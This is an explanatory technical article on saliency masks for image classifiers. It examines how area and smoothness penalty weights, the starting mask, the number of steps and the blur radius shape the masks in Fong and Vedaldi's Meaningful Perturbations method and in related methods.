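# Fixed-area extremal perturbations and the effect of area and smoothness penalties on saliency masks

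## How an optimised mask explains a classifier's decision

An image classifier, nowadays almost always a neural network, takes in a picture and returns a number for each category it can recognise. A saliency map is an overlay that marks the parts of the picture on which one of those numbers depends. One way to make a saliency map is by optimisation, in which a computer searches for a small region of the picture that keeps the number high when everything outside it is blurred. The grid of values that describes this region is called a mask. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) gave the method its present form, and new versions were still coming out in the summer of 2026.

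### The score, and why anyone wants a map of it

A classifier returns a score for each category. The last step of the network is usually softmax, which exponentiates each raw score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people treat them as probabilities. An explanation concerns a single score, such as the one for "truck", and its meaning depends on whether that score is raw or softmax. A softmax score for "truck" can rise because the evidence for a truck grew or because the evidence for a bus shrank, whereas the raw score reflects only the evidence for a truck. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, use this difference deliberately. Their masks select the features that distinguish one category from the others when they maximise the log-probability, and all the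 features that count towards that category when they maximise a score that ignores the others.

Saliency maps are useful partly because a classifier can be right for a bad reason. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of a collection of photographs in which only the polar bears stand on snow. A classifier could label every bear correctly by detecting snow, and measuring its accuracy on similar photographs would not reveal this. Fong and Vedaldi found a milder, real case. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", their mask picked out the spoon and not the jar full of sauce. When they blurred each by hand, the spoon mattered more to the classifier. They tentatively suggest that this is because the "chocolate sauce" pictures in ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used in most of this research, contain more spoons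 than jars.

Earlier maps relied on gradients. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed how fast the class score changes with each pixel. This measures sensitivity to tiny changes, not whether the score depends on the pixel being present. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pixel can have a large gradient even when the same information appears elsewhere in the image, so that removing the pixel would not lower the score. A more direct test is to remove part of the image and compute the score again. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) did this by moving a grey square across the image and monitoring the classifier's output. An optimised mask uses the same test, but the computer searches for the shape and position of the region instead of using a fixed square.

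### Blurring as a way of taking something away

A classifier needs a complete image as input, so removing pixels means replacing them with something else, and the replacement may itself count as evidence. In Dabkowski and Gal's example, a network may treat a patch of plain green as grass, which may raise the score of animals that people often photograph on grass, such as giraffes.

Most of these methods use Gaussian blur to change the pixels that are not kept, and such a change is called a perturbation. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, where a neighbour at distance d has weight exp(−d²/2σ²). A larger σ gives a wider blur, and σ = 0 leaves the pixel unchanged.

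Fong and Vedaldi compared two saliency maps for a photograph of a truck by blurring a box based on each map and measuring the change in the classifier's score. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, gave the original photograph a softmax score of 0.717 for "truck". A competing saliency method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box around the bumper raised the score to 0.850. Fong and Vedaldi's own mask covered the upper half of the truck, and blurring a box based on that mask made the score fall steeply.

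A known weakness of the test is that blur removes fine detail but leaves broad patches of colour, so it has little effect on images of seashores or mountain ranges. The colour of a region outside the mask may therefore still contribute to the classifier's score. In *Explaining by Removing*, a survey that places 26 explanation methods in one framework, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) conclude that blurring does not fully remove features, because the blurred image still depends on the pixels it was supposed to hide. Trędowicz and colleagues mix a distorted copy of the image into the hidden area because faint texture and colour cues that remain visible under simple blurring could otherwise support the score.

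### The mask and the two searches

A mask m gives every pixel u a value m(u) between 0 and 1. The blur at pixel u has width σ_max × (1 − m(u)), where σ_max is the widest blur allowed, so a value of 1 keeps the pixel unchanged and a value of 0 blurs it fully. If x is the photograph, then m ⊗ x is the photograph blurred according to the mask, and Φ(m ⊗ x) is the score that the classifier gives to the result.

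Intermediate mask values make the search feasible. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, too many to try every combination of kept and blurred pixels. If the mask values can vary smoothly, the computer can calculate which way to adjust each one to improve the score, and repeat this some hundreds of times.

The search can have one of two objectives. The preservation objective is to find a small region that keeps the score high when only that region stays sharp. For the truck, the search would blur the road, the background and the bumper, and stop when any further blurring would lower the score too much. The deletion objective is to find a small region whose blurring makes the score fall, and Fong and Vedaldi used it to find the upper half of the truck. Area, written a, is the fraction of the image that the mask selects, which is the sharp part in a preservation search and the blurred part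 in a deletion search.

The two searches can find quite different regions in the same picture. Dabkowski and Gal ran both on a photograph of seals. The smallest region that sufficed showed only part of one seal's face and some whiskers. They thought even a person would struggle to recognise it, yet the classifier was over 90% confident that it showed a seal. The smallest region whose removal destroyed the score was much larger, because the photograph contained redundant evidence for seals and all of it had to be removed. Several later methods therefore optimise both objectives at once, and Brinner and Zarrieß report that this greatly helps in finding precise boundaries.

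### Why the search needs restraint

Suppose the computer maximises only Φ(m ⊗ x). A mask of all ones, which keeps the entire photograph, already gives the full original score. Blurring the right distraction may raise the score a little, as blurring the truck's bumper did, but blurring something merely irrelevant does not. The search therefore produces an uninformative mask that keeps most of the picture. A deletion search without a limit on area can similarly succeed by blurring everything. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) penalises area because its loss, which combines preservation and deletion, would otherwise improve as the mask grows.

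The second problem is that a mask with a free value at every pixel can do more than choose a region. Abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels create edges and textures that were not in the photograph, and neural networks respond unpredictably to such patterns. Fong and Vedaldi show a mask that was meant to delete a cup but instead added fine swirls along its rim. In another photograph, where the object was a pole, the mask left the pole alone and put sharp marks in the sky. In both cases the classifier no longer gave the correct label. Dabkowski and Gal produced a mask that made almost no visible change to a photograph of a tabby cat but stopped the classifier from recognising the cat.

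In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) computed masks for 500 random ImageNet photographs. They counted the edges that appeared in each masked picture but not in the original, as a share of the original's edges. This share was extremely high for pixel masks with no smoothness requirement and almost zero for very smooth masks. One of the unsmoothed masks produced an artificial barn in a photograph of a barn. The unsmoothed masks also did best on one of the study's measures of a good explanation, which divides the share of the class probability retained by the share of the image's information retained. So a high score from a small amount of picture does not by itself show that the mask has found anything.

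An odd-looking mask may reflect real patterns in the data rather than an error of the search. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) worked with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. They kept some original pixels unchanged and replaced all the others with an average value. Classifiers stayed at least 99% confident with under 5% of the picture left on average, although people could make out nothing in what remained. New classifiers trained on such remnants lost little accuracy on the remnants of unseen pictures, so the patterns are in the data. Carter and colleagues therefore refuse to favour explanations that look sensible to humans. Fong and Vedaldi agree that artefacts explain part of what a network does, but they wanted to know how it behaves on ordinary pictures, and a mask full of swirls does not show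 that. Requiring smoothness is thus a decision about which behaviour to study. Kolek and colleagues found a drawback to smooth masks, which cannot separate a relevant fine detail from irrelevant things right beside it.

### Three terms and two weights

The usual way to impose restraint is to charge for it. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, write the general form of the earlier methods, which for preservation comes to this:

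maximise over m:  Φ(m ⊗ x) − λ · A(m) − β · S(m)

The first term rewards a high score for the masked photograph. The second, the area penalty, increases with the area of the picture that the mask selects. A(m) is the mask's average value or, in some versions, the sum of its values. The third, the smoothness penalty, increases with the mask's roughness. S(m) is most often total variation, the summed differences between adjacent pixels. The weights λ and β set how strongly each penalty counts against the score. In a deletion search, the score has the opposite sign and the area penalty applies to the blurred part.

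The area penalty cannot replace the smoothness penalty because it counts a pixel the same wherever it lies. For example, 500 fully kept pixels have an outline 90 pixel-sides long if they form a solid 20 by 25 block, and 2,000 if they are isolated specks. The area is the same in both cases, but total variation is about 22 times higher for the specks. In *EXP-CAM* (2025), which trains a network to produce masks, the area penalty alone often gave scattered speckles, and adding total variation merged them into coherent regions.

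The objective subtracts the mask's area and roughness from the classifier's score, although these are three different kinds of quantity. Fong and colleagues call the terms "not commensurate" and conclude that different values of λ and β give different masks "without a clear way of comparing them".

Near the best mask, selecting slightly more of the picture raises the score by about as much as it raises the penalty, so λ is the score that each extra unit of area must add. Karimzadeh and colleagues derive the same relation for their own loss and describe the weight as "a user preference", which is fair, though it is hard to see how a user would come to have such a preference. The table works through an invented example, with best scores for a truck photograph at four areas and the roughness term left out.

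| Area kept | Best score | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| 15% | 0.65 | 0.635 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.12 | −2.28 |

For the same classifier and photograph, the search keeps 60% of the image when the area penalty's weight λ is 0.1, 15% when λ is 1, and nothing when λ is 5. No value of λ makes it keep the best 5%, because that region scores higher than an empty mask only when λ is below 1.6, and higher than the 15% region only when λ is above 5.5.

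A weight that works in one setting also may not work in another. Doubling every raw score doesn't change the classifier's ranking of the categories, but it has the same effect on the mask as halving both the area weight λ and the smoothness weight β. For a 224 by 224 picture, measuring area in pixels instead of as a fraction of the picture makes the area penalty 50,176 times larger for the same λ. Doubling the resolution quadruples a region's pixel count but only doubles the length of its outline, so the balance between λ and β shifts too. In practice, researchers tried values until the masks looked reasonable on the pictures they had, which is awkward for a tool meant to reveal when a classifier does something people don't expect.

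Some methods still use weighted penalties. Trędowicz and colleagues, for example, subtract a weighted size term from the quality of their masks. In 2019, Fong and colleagues instead fixed the area in advance and searched for the mask of that size that maximises the classifier's score. This raises the questions of how much the earlier masks depended on the chosen weights, and whether fixing the area removes the arbitrary choice or only moves it elsewhere.

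## Meaningful Perturbations (2017): masks set by penalty weights

Meaningful Perturbations (2017) is a good case for seeing how much a mask depends on its penalty weights, because Fong and Vedaldi published their settings in detail. Their paper lists the values they normally used, and *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”* adds the values they switched to for other tasks and other parts of a network, along with some failures.

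The method is a deletion search that minimises this total:

λ1 · Σ (1 − m(u)) + λ2 · Σ |∇m(u)|^β + average of Φ(M ⊗ x) over small shifts of x

The first term is the area penalty, which adds up how much the mask removes at each of its cells u. The second is the smoothness penalty, which takes the differences ∇m(u) between each cell and its neighbours, raises each difference to the power β and adds up the results. The third term is the classifier's score for the blurred photograph, where M is the mask m enlarged to the photograph's size. By default λ1 is 0.0001, λ2 is 0.01 and β is 3.

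### One step of the search

The mask is a 28 × 28 grid, so the program adjusts 784 numbers for a photograph of 50,176 pixels. At each step it enlarges the grid to 224 × 224 and smooths it with a Gaussian blur of width 5 pixels. It shifts the mask and the photograph relative to each other by a random whole number of pixels from 0 to 3. Then it blurs the photograph according to the mask, with a maximum blur width of 10 pixels.

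GoogLeNet computes the softmax score of the target class for this picture. The program then changes all 784 numbers slightly to lower the total. It does this 300 times using Adam, a common rule for choosing the size of each change, with a learning rate of 0.1.

The random shift, or jitter, helps prevent artefacts. A mask that misleads the classifier through an exact alignment of edges and pixels stops working when the image moves by two pixels, so the search favours masks that work across positions.

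The coarse grid also makes the mask smooth, whatever the value of λ2. If each cell becomes an 8 × 8 square of pixels before the softening, a single cell set to 0 lowers the enlarged mask to only about 0.67 at that spot, which means a blur of about 3 pixels instead of 10. A 3 × 3 block of cells, 24 pixels wide, lowers it to about 0.03. The method therefore cannot fully blur anything much narrower than a tenth of the photograph.

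### The starting circle

Gradient steps lead to a mask that is better than similar masks but may not be the best overall, so the result depends on the starting mask. Fong and Vedaldi tried starting from random values and from grids filled with 0, 0.5 or 1. They found it best to start with a mask that roughly covers the object.

To find a starting mask, the program tries circles centred on the photograph, with radii of 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 175 pixels. It keeps the smallest circle whose blurring causes at least 99% of the drop in score that blurring the whole photograph would cause. For example, if the photograph scores 0.717 and its fully blurred version 0.001, blurring the circle must bring the score down to about 0.008 or lower. If no circle does this, the search starts with everything blurred. The program softens the circle's edge so that it doesn't cause artefacts, and shrinks the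 result to 28 × 28 cells.

This starting mask adds two choices that are not in the formula, the 99% threshold and the central position. A central circle suits photographs whose subject is in the middle. If the object is near a corner, the circle may have to cover most of the picture before the score falls far enough, and the search then has only 300 steps to trim a very large region.

### What the weights charge

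Because the score here is a softmax score, λ1 and λ2 are in units of probability. Blurring one cell completely adds 0.0001 to the area penalty, so blurring all 784 cells adds about 0.08. This total is also the equivalent weight when area is measured as a fraction of the picture. With the default settings, blurring a further 1% of the picture reduces the total loss only if it lowers the score by at least about 0.0008.

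A jump from 1 to 0 between two neighbouring cells incurs the same smoothness penalty for any β, but the penalty on a gradual slope depends strongly on β. If the mask descends from 1 to 0 in four steps of 0.25, the penalty falls to 4 × 0.25³, or one sixteenth, when β is 3, and to a quarter when β is 2. A β of 3 therefore penalizes gradual slopes very little compared with sharp edges. The table lists the default penalties for a few shapes.

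| Region blurred | Area charge | Smoothness charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.040 |
| Two separate cells | 0.0002 | 0.08 | 0.080 |
| 10 × 10 block, sharp edge | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 10 × 10 block, edge in four steps | 0.01 | about 0.025 | about 0.035 |
| Whole picture | 0.078 | 0 | 0.078 |

Fully blurring two isolated cells incurs a slightly larger penalty than blurring the entire photograph. The mask that lowers the score with the least penalty is usually one broad region with soft edges, and λ2 contributes more to this than λ1. This fits a later observation by Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*, that the 2017 masks consistently formed a single connected region and missed separate objects of the same class.

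The same weights also limit the mask more for some photographs than for others. A mask that blurs nothing has no penalties, so its total is the original score. The best mask's total cannot be higher, so its penalties cannot exceed the original score. If a photograph scores 0.7, the mask can blur every cell and stay well below that limit, but if it scores 0.003, the mask can blur at most 30 cells, about 4% of the picture.

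Such low scores occur among the 50 "sunglasses" photographs in ImageNet's validation set, for which Fong and Vedaldi show default masks. GoogLeNet labels only four of the photographs correctly. In 31 of the 50, the score for "sunglasses" is lower than the area penalty for blurring the whole image, and in 17 it is below 0.01. Fong and Vedaldi report that the masks nonetheless highlighted the glasses in most of the photographs, and conclude that the network had learned reasonably well what sunglasses look like. In four photographs the score rounds to 0.000, so the best mask could blur at most about five cells. Any larger region in those masks would have to come from the starting circle and the limit of 300 steps, not from the balance set by the penalty weights.

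### Different weights for finding objects

Fong and Vedaldi also tested whether their masks could locate objects. For about 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, they drew a box around the highlighted region and compared it with a hand-drawn box around the main object. They counted an error when the area shared by the two boxes was less than half their combined area.

Drawing a box from a saliency map requires a cut-off for what counts as highlighted, and "Meaningful Perturbations" uses three rules. Value thresholding keeps points above a set fraction of the map's range. Energy thresholding keeps the strongest points that together hold a set share of the map's total. Mean thresholding keeps points above a set multiple of the map's average. The cut-off for each rule was chosen on separate photographs.

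For this test, Fong and Vedaldi raised λ1 from 0.0001 to 0.001, lowered β from 3 to 2, and minimised the summed scores of the network's five highest-ranked classes instead of the score of one class. With mean thresholding on 5,000 held-out training photographs, the new settings gave 39.6% and the defaults 41.9%. The supplement labels these figures accuracy rates, but they must be error rates, since Fong and Vedaldi chose the settings with the lower figure. The table gives the validation errors for both versions of the method and for competing maps.

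| Map | Value | Energy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, localisation settings | 44.0% | 43.1% | 43.2% |
| Mask, default settings | 48.4% | 46.1% | 46.0% |
| Gradient | 46.0% | 43.9% | 41.7% |
| Guided backpropagation | 50.2% | 47.0% | 42.0% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 46.1% | 38.7% | 39.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1% | 48.0% | 47.5% |
| Occlusion | 51.2% | 49.4% | 48.6% |

Like the gradient map, the two backpropagation maps send a signal backwards through the network, but they use different rules. Grad-CAM combines the outputs of a late layer, and occlusion uses Zeiler and Fergus's sliding square.

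The localisation settings lowered the mask's error by 4.4, 3.0 and 2.8 percentage points under the three rules. Under value thresholding, this moved the mask from fourth to first among the six methods. Fong and Vedaldi report that their method beats Grad-CAM under all three rules, but with the default settings it would have lost under value thresholding, with an error of 48.4% against 48.1%. The mask beat the plain gradient under two rules with the localisation settings and under none with the defaults.

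These results do not isolate the effect of λ1, because three settings changed at once. A larger λ1 by itself should shrink the blurred region. Targeting five classes should enlarge it, since there is more evidence to remove, and Fong and Vedaldi wanted to cover more of the object. It also makes the same λ1 less strict, because the sum of five probabilities is larger than any one of them, so blurring can lower the score by more. Lowering β to 2 increases the smoothness penalty on any sloping edge, even though λ2 stayed the same. A difference of 0.1 between neighbours now adds 0.01 instead of 0.001 before multiplication by λ2.

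The improvement of about 3 or 4 points could therefore come mostly from one change, or from large effects that partly cancelled. The cut-offs also changed. Under mean thresholding, the best one was 0.5 times the average for the new masks and 1.0 times for the default masks. A well-chosen cut-off can trim a mask that is too wide, so the errors may understate how much the masks themselves differed.

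*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) isolated the effect of the smoothness weight in a related method by comparing weights of 0 and 0.01 while keeping the area weight at 0.00002.

Localisation error is also an imperfect measure of an explanation. Fong (2020), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives the example of a classifier that has learned to associate dumbbells with the arms that hold them. A faithful map would highlight the arms, and a localisation test would count that as a mistake. Settings that lower the localisation error may therefore produce masks that fit the object's outline better but represent the classifier's reasons less accurately. In the 2017 paper, Fong and Vedaldi likewise did not expect a search for a minimal region to be especially competitive at locating whole objects.

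### Weights inside the network

The supplement has a second set of changed penalty weights, from an experiment in which Fong and Vedaldi masked a network's activations instead of the photograph. Activations are the successive grids of numbers that the network's layers compute. The experiment used two older classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16. Each mask was the same size as the layer's grid, so it needed no enlargement, softening or jitter. Fong and Vedaldi replaced the removed activations with a constant instead of blurring them.

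Meaningful Perturbations uses new weights for the layers. The table lists the weights for VGG-16, followed by the two settings used on photographs. The area penalty for the whole image is λ1 multiplied by the number of cells.

| Where the mask applies | Grid | Cells | λ1 | λ2 | Price of whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, pool1 | 112 × 112 | 12,544 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| VGG-16, pool2 | 56 × 56 | 3,136 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
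| VGG-16, pool3 | 28 × 28 | 784 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| VGG-16, pool4 | 13 × 13 | 169 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| VGG-16, pool5 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.49 |
| Photograph, default | 28 × 28 | 784 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Photograph, localisation | 28 × 28 | 784 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.78 |

Fong and Vedaldi remark that smaller activation grids need a stronger area penalty and a weaker smoothness penalty. For the area penalty, most of this is a matter of units. From the largest grid to the smallest, the number of cells falls 256-fold and λ1 rises 200-fold, so removing everything costs about the same at both ends, 0.63 and 0.49. Across all five layers, λ1 varies 200-fold but the price of the whole image only about 11-fold. (The supplement prints pool4 as 13 × 13. In a standard VGG-16 it is 14 × 14, which would make its price 0.98 and the range about 12-fold.)

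The remaining 11-fold variation follows no obvious pattern. The full-area penalty (λ1 times the number of cells) falls from 0.63 to 0.08 over the first three layers, then jumps to 0.85, because between pool3 and pool4 λ1 rises fiftyfold while the number of cells falls less than fivefold. AlexNet shows the same jump, from 0.07 at its 27 × 27 layer (λ1 = 0.0001) to 0.85 at its 13 × 13 layers (λ1 = 0.005). At 6 × 6 the penalty is 0.36. Later layers may need a higher penalty because each of their cells summarises a larger part of the photograph, but the weights look as though someone chose them by trying a few round numbers and looking at the masks.

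The cut in λ2 at the smallest grid also has to do with units, though less obviously. If a mask with a gentle slope is redrawn on a grid with half as many cells per side, each difference between neighbours doubles. At β = 3, each difference then adds eight times as much to the smoothness penalty, but the grid has a quarter as many cells, so the total penalty doubles. Going from 112 cells per side to 7 halves the grid four times, which multiplies the penalty on the same soft mask by 16. Fong and Vedaldi kept λ2 at 0.01 for the first four layers and then cut it tenfold, which undoes part of this increase. The right adjustment to λ2 depends on β, since the penalty would not change with the grid at β = 2 and would halve with each halving of the grid at β = 1.

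These calculations assume that the area term is a sum over cells, as the paper's notation indicates. The weights also support this reading. If the term were an average, the penalty for blurring the whole image would equal λ1, which is only 0.0001 in the default search and would hardly limit the mask. There would also have been little reason to raise λ1 200-fold as the grids shrank.

*explain.py*, a third-party PyTorch version of the method, does average both penalties. Its weights, 0.01 for area and 0.2 for smoothness, are 100 and 20 times the original defaults, but they restrain the mask far less because of the averaging. Blurring the whole picture incurs an area penalty of 0.01 instead of 0.08, and a single isolated cell incurs a smoothness penalty of about 0.001 instead of 0.04. This version also starts from an unblurred photograph, takes 500 steps and adds random noise to the picture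 instead of shifting it. Copying the published weights of 0.0001 and 0.01 into this code would remove nearly all restraint on the mask.

### Where the method worked and where it failed

Fong and Vedaldi tested whether the regions their masks identify matter outside the particular search that found them. They smoothed the masks for 5,000 ImageNet photographs, converted them to binary masks at various thresholds, and used these to perturb the photographs with blur, noise or a constant colour. GoogLeNet's score fell quickly in all three cases. They also drew boxes around the regions highlighted by several saliency methods and blurred the boxes. The boxes based on their masks were the smallest on average for score reductions of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%. Both results are evidence that the masks are not just artefacts, but neither test varied the penalty weights.

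The penalty weights matter more when someone reads the mask's values as measurements. For 3,558 photographs of 76 kinds of animal, Fong and Vedaldi compared the average mask value around the eyes with that around the feet. Every kind had lower values at the eyes, meaning that the search had blurred the eyes more. On average, the value at the feet was about four times the value at the eyes for small mammals and about twice for amphibians and reptiles. A large enough λ1 would push all mask values towards 1, and so push the ratio towards 1 as well. The finding that eyes matter more than feet may well hold at other penalty weights, but the size of the difference depends on those weights as well as on the classifier.

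The pointing game counts how often the highest point of a saliency map falls on the labelled object. On about 20,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with many objects, the mask succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 27.9% for always pointing at the centre and 51.0% for the best competing method. The mask again used the localisation weights. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that it gave no useful map when objects were very small, and they blame the two penalties, which suit objects that are easy to see. The coarse grid probably contributes too, because it cannot fully blur a narrow region.

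Meaningful Perturbations also tests a method that slides a soft-edged blurred circle, 35 pixels across, over the photograph and records how far the score falls at each position. This method needs no penalty weights and succeeded 45.4% of the time, 8 percentage points more than the optimised mask. The paper presents the result as support for using blur and seeking small regions, even though its own implementation performed poorly.

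The weights transferred better to other classifiers. Fong and Vedaldi selected the defaults on GoogLeNet and used them unchanged on AlexNet and VGG-16. The masks generally picked out the same or similar parts of the photographs. GoogLeNet's looked slightly better, which they attributed to the tuning. All three networks produce softmax scores, so the units were the same.

Fong and Vedaldi report that in rare cases the search did not settle on a mask, which they attribute to numerical instability. In their example, the search failed for several of the networks on a photograph of a holster that even a person would have trouble seeing. They suggest that such failures might give useful information about the quality of an image. They also saw instability in a few masks from the preservation version, and found the deletion masks better overall. When the original score is low, a preservation search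 has little evidence to amplify and may rely on artefacts.

Choosing suitable weights does not prevent artefacts either. In the 2017 paper's example of swirls along the rim of a cup, both weights were a tenth of their defaults, but the sharp marks in the sky beside the pole appeared with the default λ1, λ2 and β. In that second example, Fong and Vedaldi replaced pixels with a constant colour instead of blurring them, and targeted five classes. They note that a constant colour produces sharp contrasts more easily than blur does. In *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) list as drawbacks both the need to choose the weights and exponents and the possibility that the method degrades the score by creating artefacts.

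In 2019, Fong and colleagues found some of the 2017 masks unstable. A few missed the object completely or looked unnaturally speckled, "most likely in part" because of the trade-off between the area and smoothness penalties. They compared masks for GoogLeNet with their new masks for VGG-16, so both the network and the method differed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a recent classification of explanation methods, lists sensitivity to the area weight as the only problem that a fixed area avoids. The sizes of the penalties under the default weights suggest that the smoothness weight was at least as influential, and fixing the area does not remove its influence. The remaining settings matter too, and *SAM* (2020) later tested three of them: the number of steps, the blur radius and the random seed.

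## Measured effects of changing the settings of penalty-based masks

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen changed one setting at a time in several saliency methods, including Meaningful Perturbations, and measured how much the maps changed. A doctor who relies on a map needs to know whether other reasonable settings would have produced a different one.

The experiments used 1,735 photographs from ImageNet's validation set and four classifiers, all of which label every one of these photographs correctly. Two were the standard GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two were the same networks after adversarial training, in which a network learns to correctly label pictures that an algorithm keeps altering slightly to mislead it. These "robust" networks react less to small pixel changes but are less accurate. ResNet-50 labels 75.59% of the full validation set correctly and its robust version 56.25%.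 For GoogLeNet the figures are 68.86% and 50.94%.

The study used three similarity measures to compare two maps of the same photograph. Structural similarity compares the maps window by window for brightness, contrast and pattern. Spearman rank correlation compares how the two maps rank the pixels by importance. The third measure correlates summaries of the edge directions in each part of the maps. All three equal 1 for identical maps.

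Two maps can differ and still be equally good, so the study also scored each map for accuracy. It measured localisation error with a box test like Fong and Vedaldi's. The deletion score is the average class probability as pixels are set to zero, starting with the most important, so lower is better. The insertion score is the average class probability as pixels are added to an empty image in the same order, so higher is better. Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, not on the mask's values or size.

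For Meaningful Perturbations, Bansal and colleagues compared masks made with blur radii of 5 and 30 against the default of 10, and masks made with 10, 150 and 450 steps against the default of 300. They also started the masks from random values instead of a circle and compared the results across random seeds. They object that a centered circle may not suit datasets other than ImageNet.

### What happened to individual masks

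For the standard networks, the masks varied considerably with the number of steps. For a photograph of a studio couch, the ResNet-50 mask looked stable at step 209, noisy at steps 289, 309 and 319, stable again at 379 and 409, and noisy at 449. The default search stops at step 300, within a noisy stretch. The mask for the robust ResNet-50 reached its final form within about 10 steps. Across all the photographs, masks for the robust networks were 1.4 times more consistent across step counts, as measured by structural similarity.

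The penalty weights determine which mask has the lowest total loss, but a search that is still fluctuating when it stops may return a different mask.

As the blur radius grew from 5 to 30, the masks for ResNet-50 became sparser and noisier, while those for the robust version became smoother and more concentrated. Changing the blur radius also changes the balance between score and area, even when the area weight λ1 is constant, because a wider blur generally removes more evidence from each blurred cell while the area penalty per cell stays the same.

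Changing the random start also changed the masks. The table gives the results for each network. The number after each ± is the standard deviation across seeds, calculated for each photograph and then averaged over all the photographs.

| Classifier | Structural similarity between seeds | Localisation error | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.74 | 0.239 ± 0.146 | 0.535 ± 0.040 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 0.96 | 0.288 ± 0.073 | 0.400 ± 0.018 |
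| ResNet-50 | 0.72 | 0.265 ± 0.189 | 0.618 ± 0.056 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.95 | 0.293 ± 0.094 | 0.433 ± 0.023 |

The masks for robust networks were 1.22 times more consistent across seeds, averaged over the three similarity measures. Using a robust network doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing standard classifier, because the robust version is a different network that makes more mistakes.

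### Why averages over a dataset hide this

Researchers usually compare saliency methods by averaging a score over thousands of photographs. If a new seed raises the scores of some photographs and lowers others, the average barely changes.

In the table, a photograph's insertion score for ResNet-50 varies by about 0.056 from seed to seed. If the changes are independent between photographs, averaging over 1,735 photographs divides this variation by the square root of 1,735, about 42, which leaves roughly 0.001. A paper would report an average insertion score of 0.62 whichever seed was used.

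The average localisation error shows even less of the variation between seeds. If each photograph counts as a hit or a miss, an average deviation of 0.189 across about five seeds means at least a third of the photographs were hits with some seeds and misses with others. The average error over the whole set would change by only about half a percentage point from seed to seed.

Bansal and colleagues also found that the standard deviation of the dataset's average insertion score was 16.6 times larger when they varied the blur radius than when they varied the seed, and 74 times larger when they varied the number of steps. The step count and the blur radius therefore shift the scores of many photographs in the same direction. The seed may still matter for individual photographs, since most of its effect cancels out in the average.

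The measured effects also depend on the values tested. The step counts ran from 10 to 450, and on a standard network a search that stops after 10 steps has made little progress. Applying the same rough estimate to all four networks gives a deviation of about 0.06 from changing the step count, on an average insertion score of about 0.5. That is large enough to change the rankings in a typical table of competing methods.

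### Tests of the penalty weights themselves

Bansal and colleagues kept λ1 and the smoothness weight λ2 at their defaults throughout, so they did not measure sensitivity to these weights. Several other experiments come closer to measuring it.

*Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2019) introduced I-GOS, which keeps the 2017 formula but searches differently. At each step it averages the score's gradients at about 20 points between the current mask and a fully blurred picture, then moves in the resulting direction. Qi and colleagues ran both searches on VGG19, an image classifier, with a 28 × 28 mask and three pairs of weights, each ten times the previous pair.

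| λ1 | λ2 | 2017 search: deletion | 2017 search: insertion | I-GOS: deletion | I-GOS: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1056 | 0.5335 | 0.0825 | 0.5418 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.1178 | 0.5307 | 0.0861 | 0.5624 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.1340 | 0.5207 | 0.0899 | 0.5701 |

The smallest weights and the 500-step limit for the 2017 search match those in explain.py, third-party code that averages the penalties over the mask. On that scale, the original default for λ1 is about 0.08 and the original localisation setting is about 0.8, so the experiment covers both.

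Raising both weights a hundredfold worsened the 2017 search's deletion score by 27% and its insertion score by 2%. With I-GOS, the same change worsened deletion by 9% but improved insertion by 5%. Qi and colleagues therefore used the smallest weights for the 2017 search and the largest for I-GOS in their main comparison. The best weights for the same formula can thus differ a hundredfold depending on the algorithm that minimises it.

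These changes are small given how much the weights increased, but the scores are a poor measure of mask size. A heavier area penalty could shrink a mask a great deal while leaving the order of its pixels almost unchanged, and the deletion and insertion scores would then barely change. Because λ1 and λ2 rose together, the experiment also doesn't show which one caused the differences.

Qi and colleagues tested the smoothness penalty separately in I-GOS by removing it. With a 224 × 224 mask, insertion fell from 0.5246 to 0.3712, while deletion improved slightly, from 0.0336 to 0.0308. They interpreted this combination as a sign of adversarial masks, which lower the score without covering the evidence for the class. Insertion fell less with a 28 × 28 mask, from 0.5701 to 0.5181, where the coarse grid already provides much of the smoothness.

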